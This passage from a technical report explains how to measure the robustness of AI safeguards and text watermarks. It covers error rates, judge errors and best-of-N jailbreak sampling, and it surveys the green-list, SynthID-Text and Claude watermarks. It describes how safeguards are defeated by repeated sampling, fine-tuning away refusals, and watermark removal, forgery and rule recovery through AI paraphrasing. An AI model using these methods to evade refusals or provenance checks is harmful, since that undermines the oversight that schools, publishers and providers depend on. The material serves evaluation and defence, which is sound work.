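10. After any repair, build new attacks against the repaired version. Rerunning the old ones only shows that the designers fixed what they had already seen.
11. Publish the threat model, the strongest attack by kind and cost, the attempts that failed and the parts that nobody could test. State the conclusion as a limit, for example that no attack within 200 hours of expert work succeeded in more than 5% of cases.

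## Measuring robustness: error rates, output quality and attack cost

To conclude that no attack within some budget succeeds in more than 5% of cases, testers have to decide what counts as a success, how to treat repeated attempts and which costs to include. If the mechanism is a detector, such as a watermark detector or a content filter, they also need its error rates with and without an attack.

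### True and false positives

The true positive rate is the share of marked or forbidden cases that a mechanism correctly flags or blocks. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked or legitimate cases that it wrongly flags or blocks. A detector typically scores each text and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. A true positive rate therefore means little by itself, since a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Testers should fix the false positive rate at a level that users can tolerate and report the true positive rate at that level.

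Suppose that 500 of 10,000 student essays carry a watermark, and that the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 450 marked essays and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 others, so 83% of its flags are correct. If a rewriting tool cuts the true positive rate to 18%, the detector correctly flags only 90 essays but still wrongly flags 95, so only 49% of its flags are correct. The attack lets another 360 marked essays through and makes the remaining flags much weaker evidence. A teacher who acts on a flag is now slightly more likely to accuse an innocent student than to identify one who used the model.

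The share of correct flags also depends on how common marked essays are. If only 50 of the 10,000 essays carried the watermark, about 31% of flags would be correct even without an attack. Testers often don't know what proportion of essays are marked, which is a good reason to report the two error rates and let each school calculate its own share of correct flags.

### Why an average score is not enough

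Many papers summarise a detector's performance with a single number, often the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

Very different detectors can have the same AUC. Suppose one detector finds 60% of watermarked essays with no false positives, and finds the rest at a steady rate as the false positive rate rises to 100%. Another finds none until the false positive rate reaches 20%, then finds them all. Both have an AUC of 0.8. A school could use the first detector, but it could use the second only if it were willing to accuse a fifth of the students who had done nothing wrong.

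*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows that average accuracy can hide poor performance at low false positive rates. It studies attacks that try to work out whether a model's training data included a particular record. One simple attack guessed correctly 60% of the time on an equal mix of included and excluded records, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of records it rated most likely to be included. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified none of the included records. The paper recommends plotting the full curve of true positive rate against false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which makes very low false positive rates visible, and reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate.

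Later work on the same kind of attack follows this advice. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes a rival attack that had a competitive AUC but failed at low false positive rates. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds a partial AUC, which covers only low false positive rates and depends less on a single threshold. These papers study privacy attacks, but the same reasoning applies to watermark detectors and filters, because a false accusation or a needless refusal also does harm.

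### Success only counts if the output is useful

A test that looks only at the detector would count replacing an essay with a blank page as a perfect attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, a framework for comparing attacks on text watermarks, therefore combine removal and quality in one measure, which they call QSR:

QSR@u = (texts from which the attack removed the watermark and whose quality score is at least u) ÷ (all texts the attack produced)

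A watermark counts as removed if the detector found it before the attack but not after. The quality score comes from Prometheus, a language model built to grade text. The default value of u is 3. Li and colleagues also report a plain removal rate, calculated only from texts in which the detector found the watermark before the attack.

The choice between the two denominators affects how robust a watermark appears. Against one watermark, an attack that asks a language model to rewrite the text had a QSR of 85% on web text but only 52% on answers to general instructions. The detector had found the watermark in only 113 of the 200 answers before the attack, and the attack removed it from 112 of those. A low QSR can therefore mean that the detector often missed the watermark even before the attack, so readers need the counts at each stage.

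The quality requirement can change which attack looks strongest. On web text, an attack that rewrites only suspicious passages had the highest average removal rate, but full rewriting by a language model had the highest average QSR. The choice of quality judge can also change the ranking. In one test setting, an attack that edits individual tokens ranked first of five under PSP, a similarity measure, but fourth under Prometheus. The attack on suspicious passages ranked last under PSP and second under Prometheus. This is probably because small edits keep a text close to the original but make it worse to read. Even with the same judge, raising the required score from 3 to 4 reversed the order of the top two attacks in another setting.

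Li and colleagues did not have people rate the texts, so their results don't show which judge best matches the opinion of a teacher or an editor. They screened all 26,096 outputs for worthless text, using fixed rules and an AI assistant that inspected 251 suspicious cases. They found 254 invalid outputs, including 20 that had counted as successes at the default quality level. Excluding these did not change which attack had the highest average QSR on any dataset. However, the screen could have missed subtler losses of quality.

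Tests of refusals have a similar problem, because the automatic judge that usually scores the answers has its own true and false positive rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how its errors affect the result. If attacks really succeed at rate α, the average reported success rate is

(judge's true positive rate × α) + (judge's false positive rate × (1 − α))

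In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks really succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge recognised 76% of real successes against the first system and 90% against the second, and counted 16% of failures as successes for the first and 30% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack, since equal overall accuracy doesn't make the comparison fair.

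Automatic judges can make large errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with 6,642 human labels of models' answers under attack and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The human labels covered only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most plain refusals, which are easier to classify. The labelers also had to mark an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions it gave would not work. Testers who want to know whether an attack helps a criminal therefore need a stricter standard.

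The test requests must also be ones that the provider forbids, because a high success rate on requests it allows is weak evidence about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, which included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

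### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack fails in all 300 trials. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the attack's success rate per attempt is no more than about 1%. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*.

As in the first section's filter example, a 1% chance per attempt gives an attacker a 63% chance of success over 100 independent attempts. A mechanism could therefore stop every attack in 300 trials and still fail against most attackers who try 100 times. To show with the same confidence that an attacker who tries 100 times has at most a 5% chance of success, the testers would need about 5,800 trials without a successful attack.

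The same bound applies to false positives. A detector that flags none of 300 human-written essays may still have a false positive rate of 1%, and confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 essays without a false flag. Li and colleagues set their detectors to a target false positive rate of 1% but state that they did not measure the actual rate on separate test data.

These calculations depend on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The assumption can fail in several ways:

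- If the system has no randomness, sending it the same input 300 times amounts to a single trial.
- An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on later attempts, so the real risk is higher than 63%.
- If the provider closes accounts or repairs the weakness, later attempts may have less chance or may never happen.
- Some requests may be much easier to get through than others.

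How the chance of success varies across requests can change the result of repeated attempts, even if the average chance is the same. If every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will succeed on about 63% of them. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the rest have none, the attacker will succeed on about 43%. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the attacker will succeed on 1%.

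*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models these differences with a beta distribution, a family of curves that describes how the chances are spread between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts, *N*, the share of requests on which the attacker has not yet succeeded is roughly proportional to *N*^−α, where α is one of the curve's two parameters. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts divides this share by about 2.5. If every attempt on every request had a 1% chance of success, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts would cut the share from 37% to about 0.004%.

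The model lets testers estimate the effect of 1,000 attempts per request from 100. The paper gives the average error as 1.66 percentage points in its abstract and 1.25 in its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The estimate applies only to the requests, attack, AI model and judge tested, and it still depends on attempts at the same request being independent.

Attacks' success rates also rise at different speeds with more attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A comparison is therefore fair only if both attacks get the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 attempts at each request, while the older one had only one. With 392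 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

They also tested repetition without any special attack. They put 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model and sampled 50 answers to each, at a setting that made the answers highly varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges, but a new attack should at least beat plain repetition.

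Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model always refuses, but the judge mistakes one refusal in 1,000 for a harmful answer. If the mistakes are independent, an attack with 1,000 tries per request will appear to succeed on 63% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors disproportionately inflated the measured success rate of a mass-sampling attack that made up to 10,000 tries per request.

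Some attackers need an attack that works every time, for example because they are building a service on it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. An attack with a 90% chance per attempt is almost certain to work at least once in ten independent attempts, which is enough for someone who needs one dangerous answer, but it has only a 35% chance of working all ten times.

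### The worst of several runs

The results of many attacks depend partly on chance. For example, someone who fine-tunes open weights to remove a safeguard may get different results from runs that differ only in their random settings. Suppose five such runs produce models that comply with 4%, 6%, 5%, 7% and 68% of harmful requests. The mean is 18%, but an attacker can test all five models and keep the one that complies with 68%, so 68% is the relevant figure for security.

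The mean is still the right figure for someone who gets only one run, or who can't tell which run worked. The worst result tends to get worse as testers add runs, so it is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Five may not be enough, because if one run in ten breaks the safeguard, there is a 59% chance that none of five independent runs will break it.

### The cost of an attack

A success rate is hard to interpret without the cost of achieving it. No single unit covers every attacker, so testers should record several.

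| Cost | What to count | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Requests to the model and to the detector, counted separately | Requests made while developing the attack |
| Computation | Processor hours and type of hardware | Collecting data and training helper models |
| Money | Fees, accounts and rented hardware, with the date | Later price changes |
| Expert time | Hours of work and the skills required | Ideas that failed |
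| Risk of being caught | Blocked requests and closed accounts per success | Legal or professional penalties that testers don't face |

The last row matters mainly for hosted models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because sending them harmful requests often got accounts suspended. In the filter example, if the provider closed each account after ten blocked requests, an attacker would use about ten accounts per success on average.

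Run times can be misleading if they cover only part of the work. In the tests by Li and colleagues, one attack took between 5 and 9 seconds to edit 100 texts, but this excludes the time spent collecting other texts and inferring the watermark's rule from them. Another attack forged 100 texts in 11 to 12 hours with about 20,000 queries, again excluding preparation. The paper gives no figures for money or expert time, so it can't show which attack would be cheaper for a real attacker.

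Preparation costs matter less to attackers who produce many texts. Suppose one attack costs $5,000 to prepare and one cent per text, while another needs no preparation and costs 50 cents per text. The second is cheaper up to about 10,200 texts. A student with a single essay would never choose the first, but a disinformation group with 100,000 posts would, because it would pay $6,000 for the first attack and $50,000 for the second.

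These results are clearest as a curve of success rate against the attacker's budget. For each budget, the curve shows the highest success rate that any tested attack achieved within it. The curve can't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use an attack that needs less. It should stop at the largest budget tested, since any extension is a forecast. Separate curves for queries, money and expert time are usually more informative than one that converts everything to dollars. Readers can then look up the success rate at the budget of the attacker they are worried about, or find the budget at which success reaches a level they can't accept.

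### Harm to legitimate users

A provider can often improve a mechanism's score against attackers by making it stricter, but this makes the model less useful to everyone else. Testers should therefore report wrongful flags, refusals of legitimate requests, delay and lost quality alongside the attack results, all for the same version and threshold.

Even a low false positive rate can affect many people. Suppose a filter handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. If it blocks 95% of the forbidden requests and 0.5% of the others, it blocks 95 forbidden requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

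An overall error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the false positive rate is 1% and the errors are independent, a student who submits 20 unwatermarked essays has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful flag. But the errors may not be independent, since a detector that reacts to a particular writing style could flag a few students repeatedly and the rest never. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found groups of records whose false positive rate was up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset. That study concerned privacy attacks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to watermarks or filters, but the result is a reason to report false positives by language, subject and type of user.

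*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to identify models and their outputs, defines the loss in quality as the usefulness of the original minus that of the marked version. Usefulness may mean accuracy on a task or readers' preferences, depending on the product. Average delay can hide rare long waits, because a filter that usually adds a tenth of a second may occasionally add ten seconds. Reporting the delay that only one request in a hundred exceeds would reveal them.

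### Coverage of ordinary and adversarial changes

Testers usually try a mechanism against many changes, and readers want to know how many it survives. Liu and colleagues propose a coverage measure. For each change, the testers measure both error rates and check them against limits chosen beforehand:

Coverage = (changes after which the true positive rate is at or above its minimum and the false positive rate is at or below its maximum) ÷ (all changes tested)

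A watermark's ordinary coverage is the share of ordinary changes, such as translation or model compression, after which it stays within both limits. If it does so after eight of ten changes, its ordinary coverage is 0.8. A second figure gives the same share for changes that an adaptive attacker chooses in order to remove or forge the identifying signal. The first figure measures robustness to accidental change, and the second measures security.

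Both coverage figures depend on which changes the testers include. A designer could raise the coverage of an image watermark by counting ten similar compression settings as ten changes. For ordinary use, weighting each change by how often it happens would give a more realistic figure. Adversarial coverage is harder to interpret, because a watermark with a coverage of 0.9 still fails against anyone who can use the one attack in ten that works. Liu and colleagues note that this figure is meaningful only within a stated threat model. It is best read as a summary of the attacks the testers tried, alongside the result for the most damaging attack that left the output useful.

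### What a robustness report must contain

At a minimum, a report should include:

1. The threat model, the date of the test, and the exact version and settings of the mechanism.
2. The true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, before and after each attack, with the number of marked and unmarked cases.
3. The false positive rate measured on data that the testers did not use to set the threshold, broken down by relevant groups.
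4. The expected share of correct flags or blocks at one or more realistic proportions of marked or forbidden cases.
5. The full condition for success, including the quality judge, the required score and how often the judge agreed with people for each attack and system.
6. The number of cases at each stage, including any that the testers excluded or could not score.
7. The number of attempts per case, whether one success was enough, and an upper bound wherever no attempt succeeded.
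8. The number of separate runs, with the worst result as well as the mean.
9. A curve of success against budget, including preparation costs, with plain repetition or another simple attack for comparison.
10. Wrongful flags, refusals, delay and lost quality for legitimate users at the same settings.
11. The list of ordinary and adversarial changes behind any coverage figure, with the result for each.

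## Watermarks in generated text

Software can slightly change many pixels in a picture without anyone noticing, but readers tend to notice a wrong word. Current text watermarks therefore rely on choices a language model has to make anyway. At many points in a text, several words would work equally well, and a secret key can determine which one the model writes.

### How a key steers the next token

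A language model writes one token at a time. Its vocabulary typically contains 50,000 tokens or more, and at each step the model scores every token for how well it would continue the text. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might give "overcast" a probability of 50%, "grey" 30% and "sugary" almost nothing. The software then uses a random number to choose a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

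A watermark changes the last part of this process. The software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The output determines which tokens the watermark favours at that position. Because the preceding words keep changing, the watermark may favour "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, and a reader sees no pattern. Anyone with the key can recompute the favoured tokens from the text, without the model or the user's prompt, and check whether they occur more often than they would by chance.

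### The green-list scheme

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In the version with a secret key, the software does the following for each token:

1. It gets the model's score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It uses the key and the preceding token or tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a fixed share *g* of all tokens, and a red list.
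3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It turns the adjusted scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

If δ is 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. When two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. The bias makes little difference when the model is almost certain of a red token. A red token with a probability of 99.9% still has a 99.3% chance of being chosen if every alternative is green. A stricter version in the same paper bans red tokens. This leaves a stronger watermark but may prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

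To test a text, the detector counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens and g is the green share. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use about gT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. The *z* score therefore measures how many standard deviations the text lies above what chance predicts. With a threshold of 4, the theoretical false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000. To keep to this rate in practice, the detector should count a repeated phrase only once. Otherwise, a person who writes "Barack Obama" thirty times could trigger it by accident.

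Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the tokens are green. About 100 would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so *z* is 30/7.1, or 4.2, and the detector flags the text. Now suppose someone replaces half of the tokens without regard to the key. On average, 65 of the 100 remaining tokens and 50 of the 100 new ones are green. The expected count falls to 115 and the expected *z* to 2.1, which is well below the threshold.

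This calculation assumes that the replacements don't affect the tokens around them. But each token helps determine the green list for the next one, so replacing a token can also change whether the next one counts as green. If the list depends on one preceding token and the replacements are scattered at random, only about a quarter of the tokens are unchanged and still have their original list. The expected *z* is then about 1.1. If the replacements instead cover one continuous half of the text, the expected *z* stays close to 2.1.

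The result also depends on how strong the mark was originally. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using a green share of one half and a δ of 2. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives a *z* of 8.4. Replacing a continuous half of such a text would still leave an expected *z* of 4.2. The detector found 98.4% of the marked texts and produced no false positives, although a sample of that size can only show that the false positive rate is below about 0.6%. With a δ of 1, it found only 77%. Raising δ strengthens the mark but pushes the model further from the words it would otherwise have chosen.

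Length helps too, because *z* grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If 65% of the tokens are green, an 800-token text has a *z* of 8.5, twice that of a 200-token text. If half of the 800 tokens were then replaced in one block with unwatermarked text, *z* would still be about 4.2. A claim that a watermark survives the replacement of half the words therefore means little without the length of the text and the original strength of the watermark.

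### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Google's Gemini chatbot uses a different design called SynthID-Text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, a paper from Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, describe how it chooses each token through a small knockout tournament. A tournament with three rounds works like this:

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed.
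2. Three functions use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary three separate marks, each either 0 or 1.
3. The software draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities. A likely token can appear several times among them.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first mark goes through, and chance settles ties.
5. The four winners meet in new pairs and compete on the second mark, and the last two compete on the third. The model writes the final winner.

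The detector recomputes the marks for every token in a text and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for text written without the key and higher for watermarked text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments. More rounds provide more evidence per token, but each round reduces the variety among the candidates, so each later round adds less evidence.

Unlike the green list, a tournament with exactly two competitors in each match preserves the probability that the model gave each token, averaged over the possible seeds. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and its only alternative has 10%. If each token is equally likely to be green or red and δ is 2, the green list lowers the likelier token's average probability to about 83%, while the tournament keeps it at 90%. Letting more than two tokens compete in each match gives a stronger signal but loses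 this guarantee.

To check that the watermark doesn't make answers worse in ordinary use, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02% between the watermarked and unwatermarked models, and neither difference was statistically significant. Human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also showed no significant preference. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks of this kind are vulnerable to attacks that remove them, forge them or recover their rules, and that paraphrasing by a language model weakens them.

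### Why short, factual and exact text carries little signal

Both designs depend on the model having more than one plausible next word. In a one-round tournament between two equally likely words, the software draws the same word twice half of the time, and the key then has no influence on the choice. When it draws two different words, the winner has a mark of 1 three times out of four. Overall, 62.5% of the chosen words have a mark of 1, compared with 50% by chance. If the model is certain of the next word, the software draws that word every time and the figure stays at 50%.

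The AI company Anthropic now watermarks the text of its Claude models, and its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives everyday examples of text that is hard to watermark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark cannot influence the choice of word. The same applies to the answer to 2 + 2 and to much of a computer program, although comments in the code can be worded more freely. If a person asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, the watermark can affect only the few words that Claude changes.

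The green-list formula shows how much such passages weaken the signal. Suppose the model has a real choice at only 50 of 200 positions and picks a green token at 80% of those. At the other 150, half the tokens are green by chance. The expected number of green tokens is 40 + 75 = 115, so *z* is only 2.1, the same as in the example where someone replaced half of the text. It would take about 710 tokens of this kind of writing for *z* to reach 4.

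The failures that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found fit this explanation. In one, the model had reproduced a sports interview almost word for word from its training data, and *z* was −1.1. In another, a fixed format for dates and times left the model few choices. When they set aside the quarter of texts with the least freedom of choice, the detector found all the rest. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models and models trained on human feedback tend to be more certain of their next word. A detection rate measured on a small research model may therefore be too optimistic for a more capable one.

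A detector can also leave a text unclassified when there is too little evidence. This keeps both error rates low on the texts it classifies, but anyone reporting those rates should also report how many texts it left unclassified.

### Removal, forgery and rule recovery

Attackers can try to remove a watermark or forge it, which some papers call scrubbing and spoofing. They can also try to infer enough of the secret rule to help with either, an attack called rule recovery, or stealing.

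An attacker can recover the watermark's rule because the key leaves a statistical trace in the text. In a green-list scheme that looks back at one token, the same preceding token always produces the same green list. Someone who collects enough marked text can therefore look for unusually common continuations, which are probably green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that this becomes much harder if the list depends on more of the preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a complete table for one preceding token has 2.5 billion entries, and a table for two has 125 trillion. However, an attacker may need only the lists for common words.

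Basing each list on more preceding tokens makes the rule harder to recover but the mark easier to remove. If each list depends on five preceding tokens, changing one token disturbs the lists for the next five, so ordinary editing destroys the mark more quickly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three preceding tokens for the simple scheme. They also describe a more complicated rule that avoids most of the damage from editing, and the option of switching among several keys, which makes the frequencies less revealing but requires the detector to test each key.

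An attacker who knows the rule can remove the watermark with fewer changes, which should do less damage to the writing. Take a text in which 160 of 200 tokens are green, so that *z* is 8.5. An attacker who knows the lists can bring *z* below 4 by swapping 32 green tokens for red ones. Someone who replaces tokens blindly would need about 107 replacements to reach the same expected count, because a fifth of the tokens removed would be red and half of those put in would be green. Both figures ignore the effect of replacements on neighbouring lists.

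An opponent who knows the rule for choosing green tokens can also forge the watermark. Any 200-token text with 129 green tokens gets a *z* of 4.1, whoever wrote it. The theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 doesn't cover forgery, because it applies only to writers who don't know the rule. A test on thousands of human essays could find no false positives even though an informed opponent can produce one at will.

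### Six watermarks in MarkSec

Li and colleagues used their MarkSec framework to test six watermarks on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the watermarks, including the green list, adjust the model's token scores, two reshape the probabilities, and SynthID-Text changes the random draw. The attackers knew neither the key nor the model's weights, and none of the five general removal attacks used the detector. In the simplest attack, a language model rewrote the whole text while keeping its meaning. Another attack used a second model to find the passages most likely to carry the mark and rewrote only those.

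The table gives averages over the three models for these two attacks on web text. The first figure in each pair is the share of detected marks that the attack removed. The second is QSR, the share of all texts in which the attack removed the mark and left the writing at adequate quality.

| Watermark | What it adjusts | Marks found before rewriting | Full rewriting: removed / QSR | Suspicious passages: removed / QSR |
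|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Scores | 96% | 79% / 69% | 87% / 53% |
| Unigram | Scores | 81% | 84% / 63% | 93% / 52% |
| SIR | Scores | 72% | 81% / 55% | 84% / 42% |
| UW | Probabilities | 87% | 95% / 78% | 97% / 54% |
| DIP | Probabilities | 79% | 94% / 70% | 94% / 47% |
| SynthID-Text | Random draw | 97% | 89% / 82% | 86% / 57% |

Rewriting suspicious passages removed slightly more marks overall than full rewriting, 90% against 87%. But its average QSR, which also accounts for quality, was much lower, at 51% against 69%. Averaged across models, full rewriting led for every watermark in the table, though it did not lead on every model. With SynthID-Text on the Qwen model, rewriting suspicious passages did slightly better, and with the green list on the Llama model, a system built for paraphrasing did best.

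The gap was even wider for an attack that edits individual tokens. On the Llama and Qwen models, it removed the SynthID-Text mark from 186 of the 191 texts where the detector had found it, but only 49 of the edited texts were good enough. Full rewriting removed the mark from 178 of 192 texts, and 170 of the rewritten texts were good enough. Full rewriting was therefore the strongest general attack, and it needed only access to another language model and no knowledge of the watermark.

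The table doesn't rank the watermarks by security. SIR has the lowest QSR for full rewriting partly because the detector often failed to find its watermark even before the attack. Li and colleagues tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text, not the systems that Google and Anthropic run. The results are good evidence that rewriting usually defeats this kind of watermark, but they don't show how often it would remove the watermark from Gemini's or Claude's text.

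Li and colleagues also tested five attacks that first recover part of the rule, but only against the green-list scheme on the Llama model. The best one trains a model to imitate the marked output and uses that model to guide the rewriting. Its QSR ranged from 60% to 83% across four settings of the watermark, compared with 59% to 80% for the best general attack. It scored higher than the best general attack in two settings and lower in the other two, while the other four attacks scored lower in all four. Recovering the rule may make removal more precise in theory, but it gave little advantage over ordinary rewriting in these tests.

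One forgery method produced texts that the detector accepted as watermarked 98% to 100% of the time, while it accepted none of the unmarked texts. However, only 47% to 64% of the forgeries both passed the detector and met the quality requirement. An attacker who wanted thousands of convincing forgeries would therefore have to discard about half of the output. Getting a single convincing forgery is easier because the attacker can make several attempts and keep the best. If each attempt independently had a 47% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 96% of the time. The attacker needs to query the watermarked model and see its token probabilities, which a hosting provider can withhold.

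A second forgery method got past the detector only 0% to 1% of the time, but when the same researchers used the information it recovered to remove watermarks, they erased 75% to 88% of detected marks. In the two settings where the green list depended on three preceding tokens, the successful forgery method removed no marks, but its forgeries still passed. A single score for "rule recovery" would have hidden these differences, so a test should measure separately how well the recovered information works for forgery and for removal.

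### The Claude watermark

Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic announced the next major deployment in a help-desk article, saying it would watermark text from Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported the plan the next day. Anthropic was preparing to meet European Union (EU) rules on marking AI-generated content, under a code of practice it had signed. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region.

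Three days later, Anthropic explained that it would use a version of SynthID-Text. The key and a few preceding words would determine low-stakes choices between words. The watermark would contain no hidden characters or information identifying the user. Anthropic did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the system, and Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that the exact production settings remain private.

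Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty with short, factual, proofread and exact text. It also said that light editing would probably not remove the watermark completely but that replacing every word would, though a text rewritten so thoroughly might no longer count as AI-generated. This point is reasonable for a person who rewrites an essay by hand, but it doesn't cover the most successful attack in MarkSec, in which a second AI model does the rewriting.

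A detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that a press release drafted by a person could test positive after Claude had tidied or translated it. This is less likely when Claude changes little, since correcting a few commas leaves almost no evidence of the mark.

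Press coverage added details that are harder to confirm. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* reported that text would carry a mark only if it was longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Anthropic's explanation mentions no minimum, only that confidence grows with length. In Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response*, the head of research at GPTZero, which sells a rival kind of AI detector, said that watermarking subtly lowers writing quality. Google's test on Gemini found no such effect. Anthropic also reported none in its internal tests but did not release the data.

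Tools advertised as removing the watermark appeared within days. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that nobody had verified these claims because Anthropic had not released its detection method. Many of the tools did not change word choices, which carry this watermark. On 14 August, Anthropic still described the watermark as a feature of future models, so there may have been no watermarked Claude text when the first tools appeared.

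Without the detector, a user who tries to remove a watermark can't tell whether the removal worked, the text is still marked, or the text never carried enough signal to detect. Commercial AI detectors don't help, because they look for stylistic habits and don't have the key. Researchers can build a copy of SynthID-Text with their own key and attack that, as Li and colleagues did. Such a test can show that a type of attack is promising, but the attack may be more or less effective against Claude's settings.

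Outsiders also could not check Anthropic's own claim that light editing would probably leave the watermark detectable. Neither its August explanation nor its later help page gives a true or false positive rate.

By early December 2026, the watermark covered many more models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists new models and older ones back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes certain sampling settings from their defaults. These settings control how randomly the model chooses each token, and a watermark that works through random choices has less to work with when the choices are less random. Tests run only at the default settings would miss this problem.

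Anthropic was also offering the detector in a private preview to eligible organisations, including regulators, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. In November, Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test a text. Researchers with access can now test the removal claims directly, but whoever decides which researchers get access also influences how independent the evidence will be.

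Claude's watermark identifies only text generated by Claude. A school or newspaper that wanted to check for several AI systems would need a detector for each, because every provider has its own key and possibly its own method. OpenAI had concentrated on signals for images and audio, but ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) reported in August that the company had promised to extend them to text.

### Trivial to remove, or good enough for casual use?

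A month before the Claude announcement, Goedecke (2026) argued in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that text watermarks would fail against anyone who wanted to avoid them. Since the mark consists of word choices, even a fairly weak model that doesn't watermark its output can remove it by paraphrasing the text. He also expected the EU rules to lead to a free public detector, which would let people keep changing a text until it passed. He thought pressure to make watermarks work together would force providers to publish their methods, undermining the secrecy he believed text watermarks depend on.

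The MarkSec results largely support his first argument. Full rewriting removed 87% of detected marks on average, with no special skill or access. But "always" is too strong, because 13% of the marks survived, and a person who can't query the detector doesn't know whether theirs is one of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had also pointed out that rewriting with a weaker model lowers the quality of the text, and that someone with an equally good unmarked model would have no reason to use the marked one. That defence weakens as freely available models improve. In the SynthID-Text tests on two models, 170 of the 178 successful rewrites met the automatic judge's standard for quality.

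His prediction about a public detector had not come true by December 2026. The argument about secrecy is less convincing. Google published SynthID-Text in 2024, and the design assumes that only the key stays secret. Publishing a method makes it easier to study but doesn't reveal the key.

The opposing view is that a text watermark is useful as long as it survives what most people do to a text, which is usually just copying it, shortening it or changing a few words. Dathathri and colleagues present watermarking as one method to use alongside others. The head of Copyleaks, another company that sells AI detection, likewise called the Claude watermark one signal among several in Tom's Guide. He has a commercial reason to say so, but his view fits the technical evidence.

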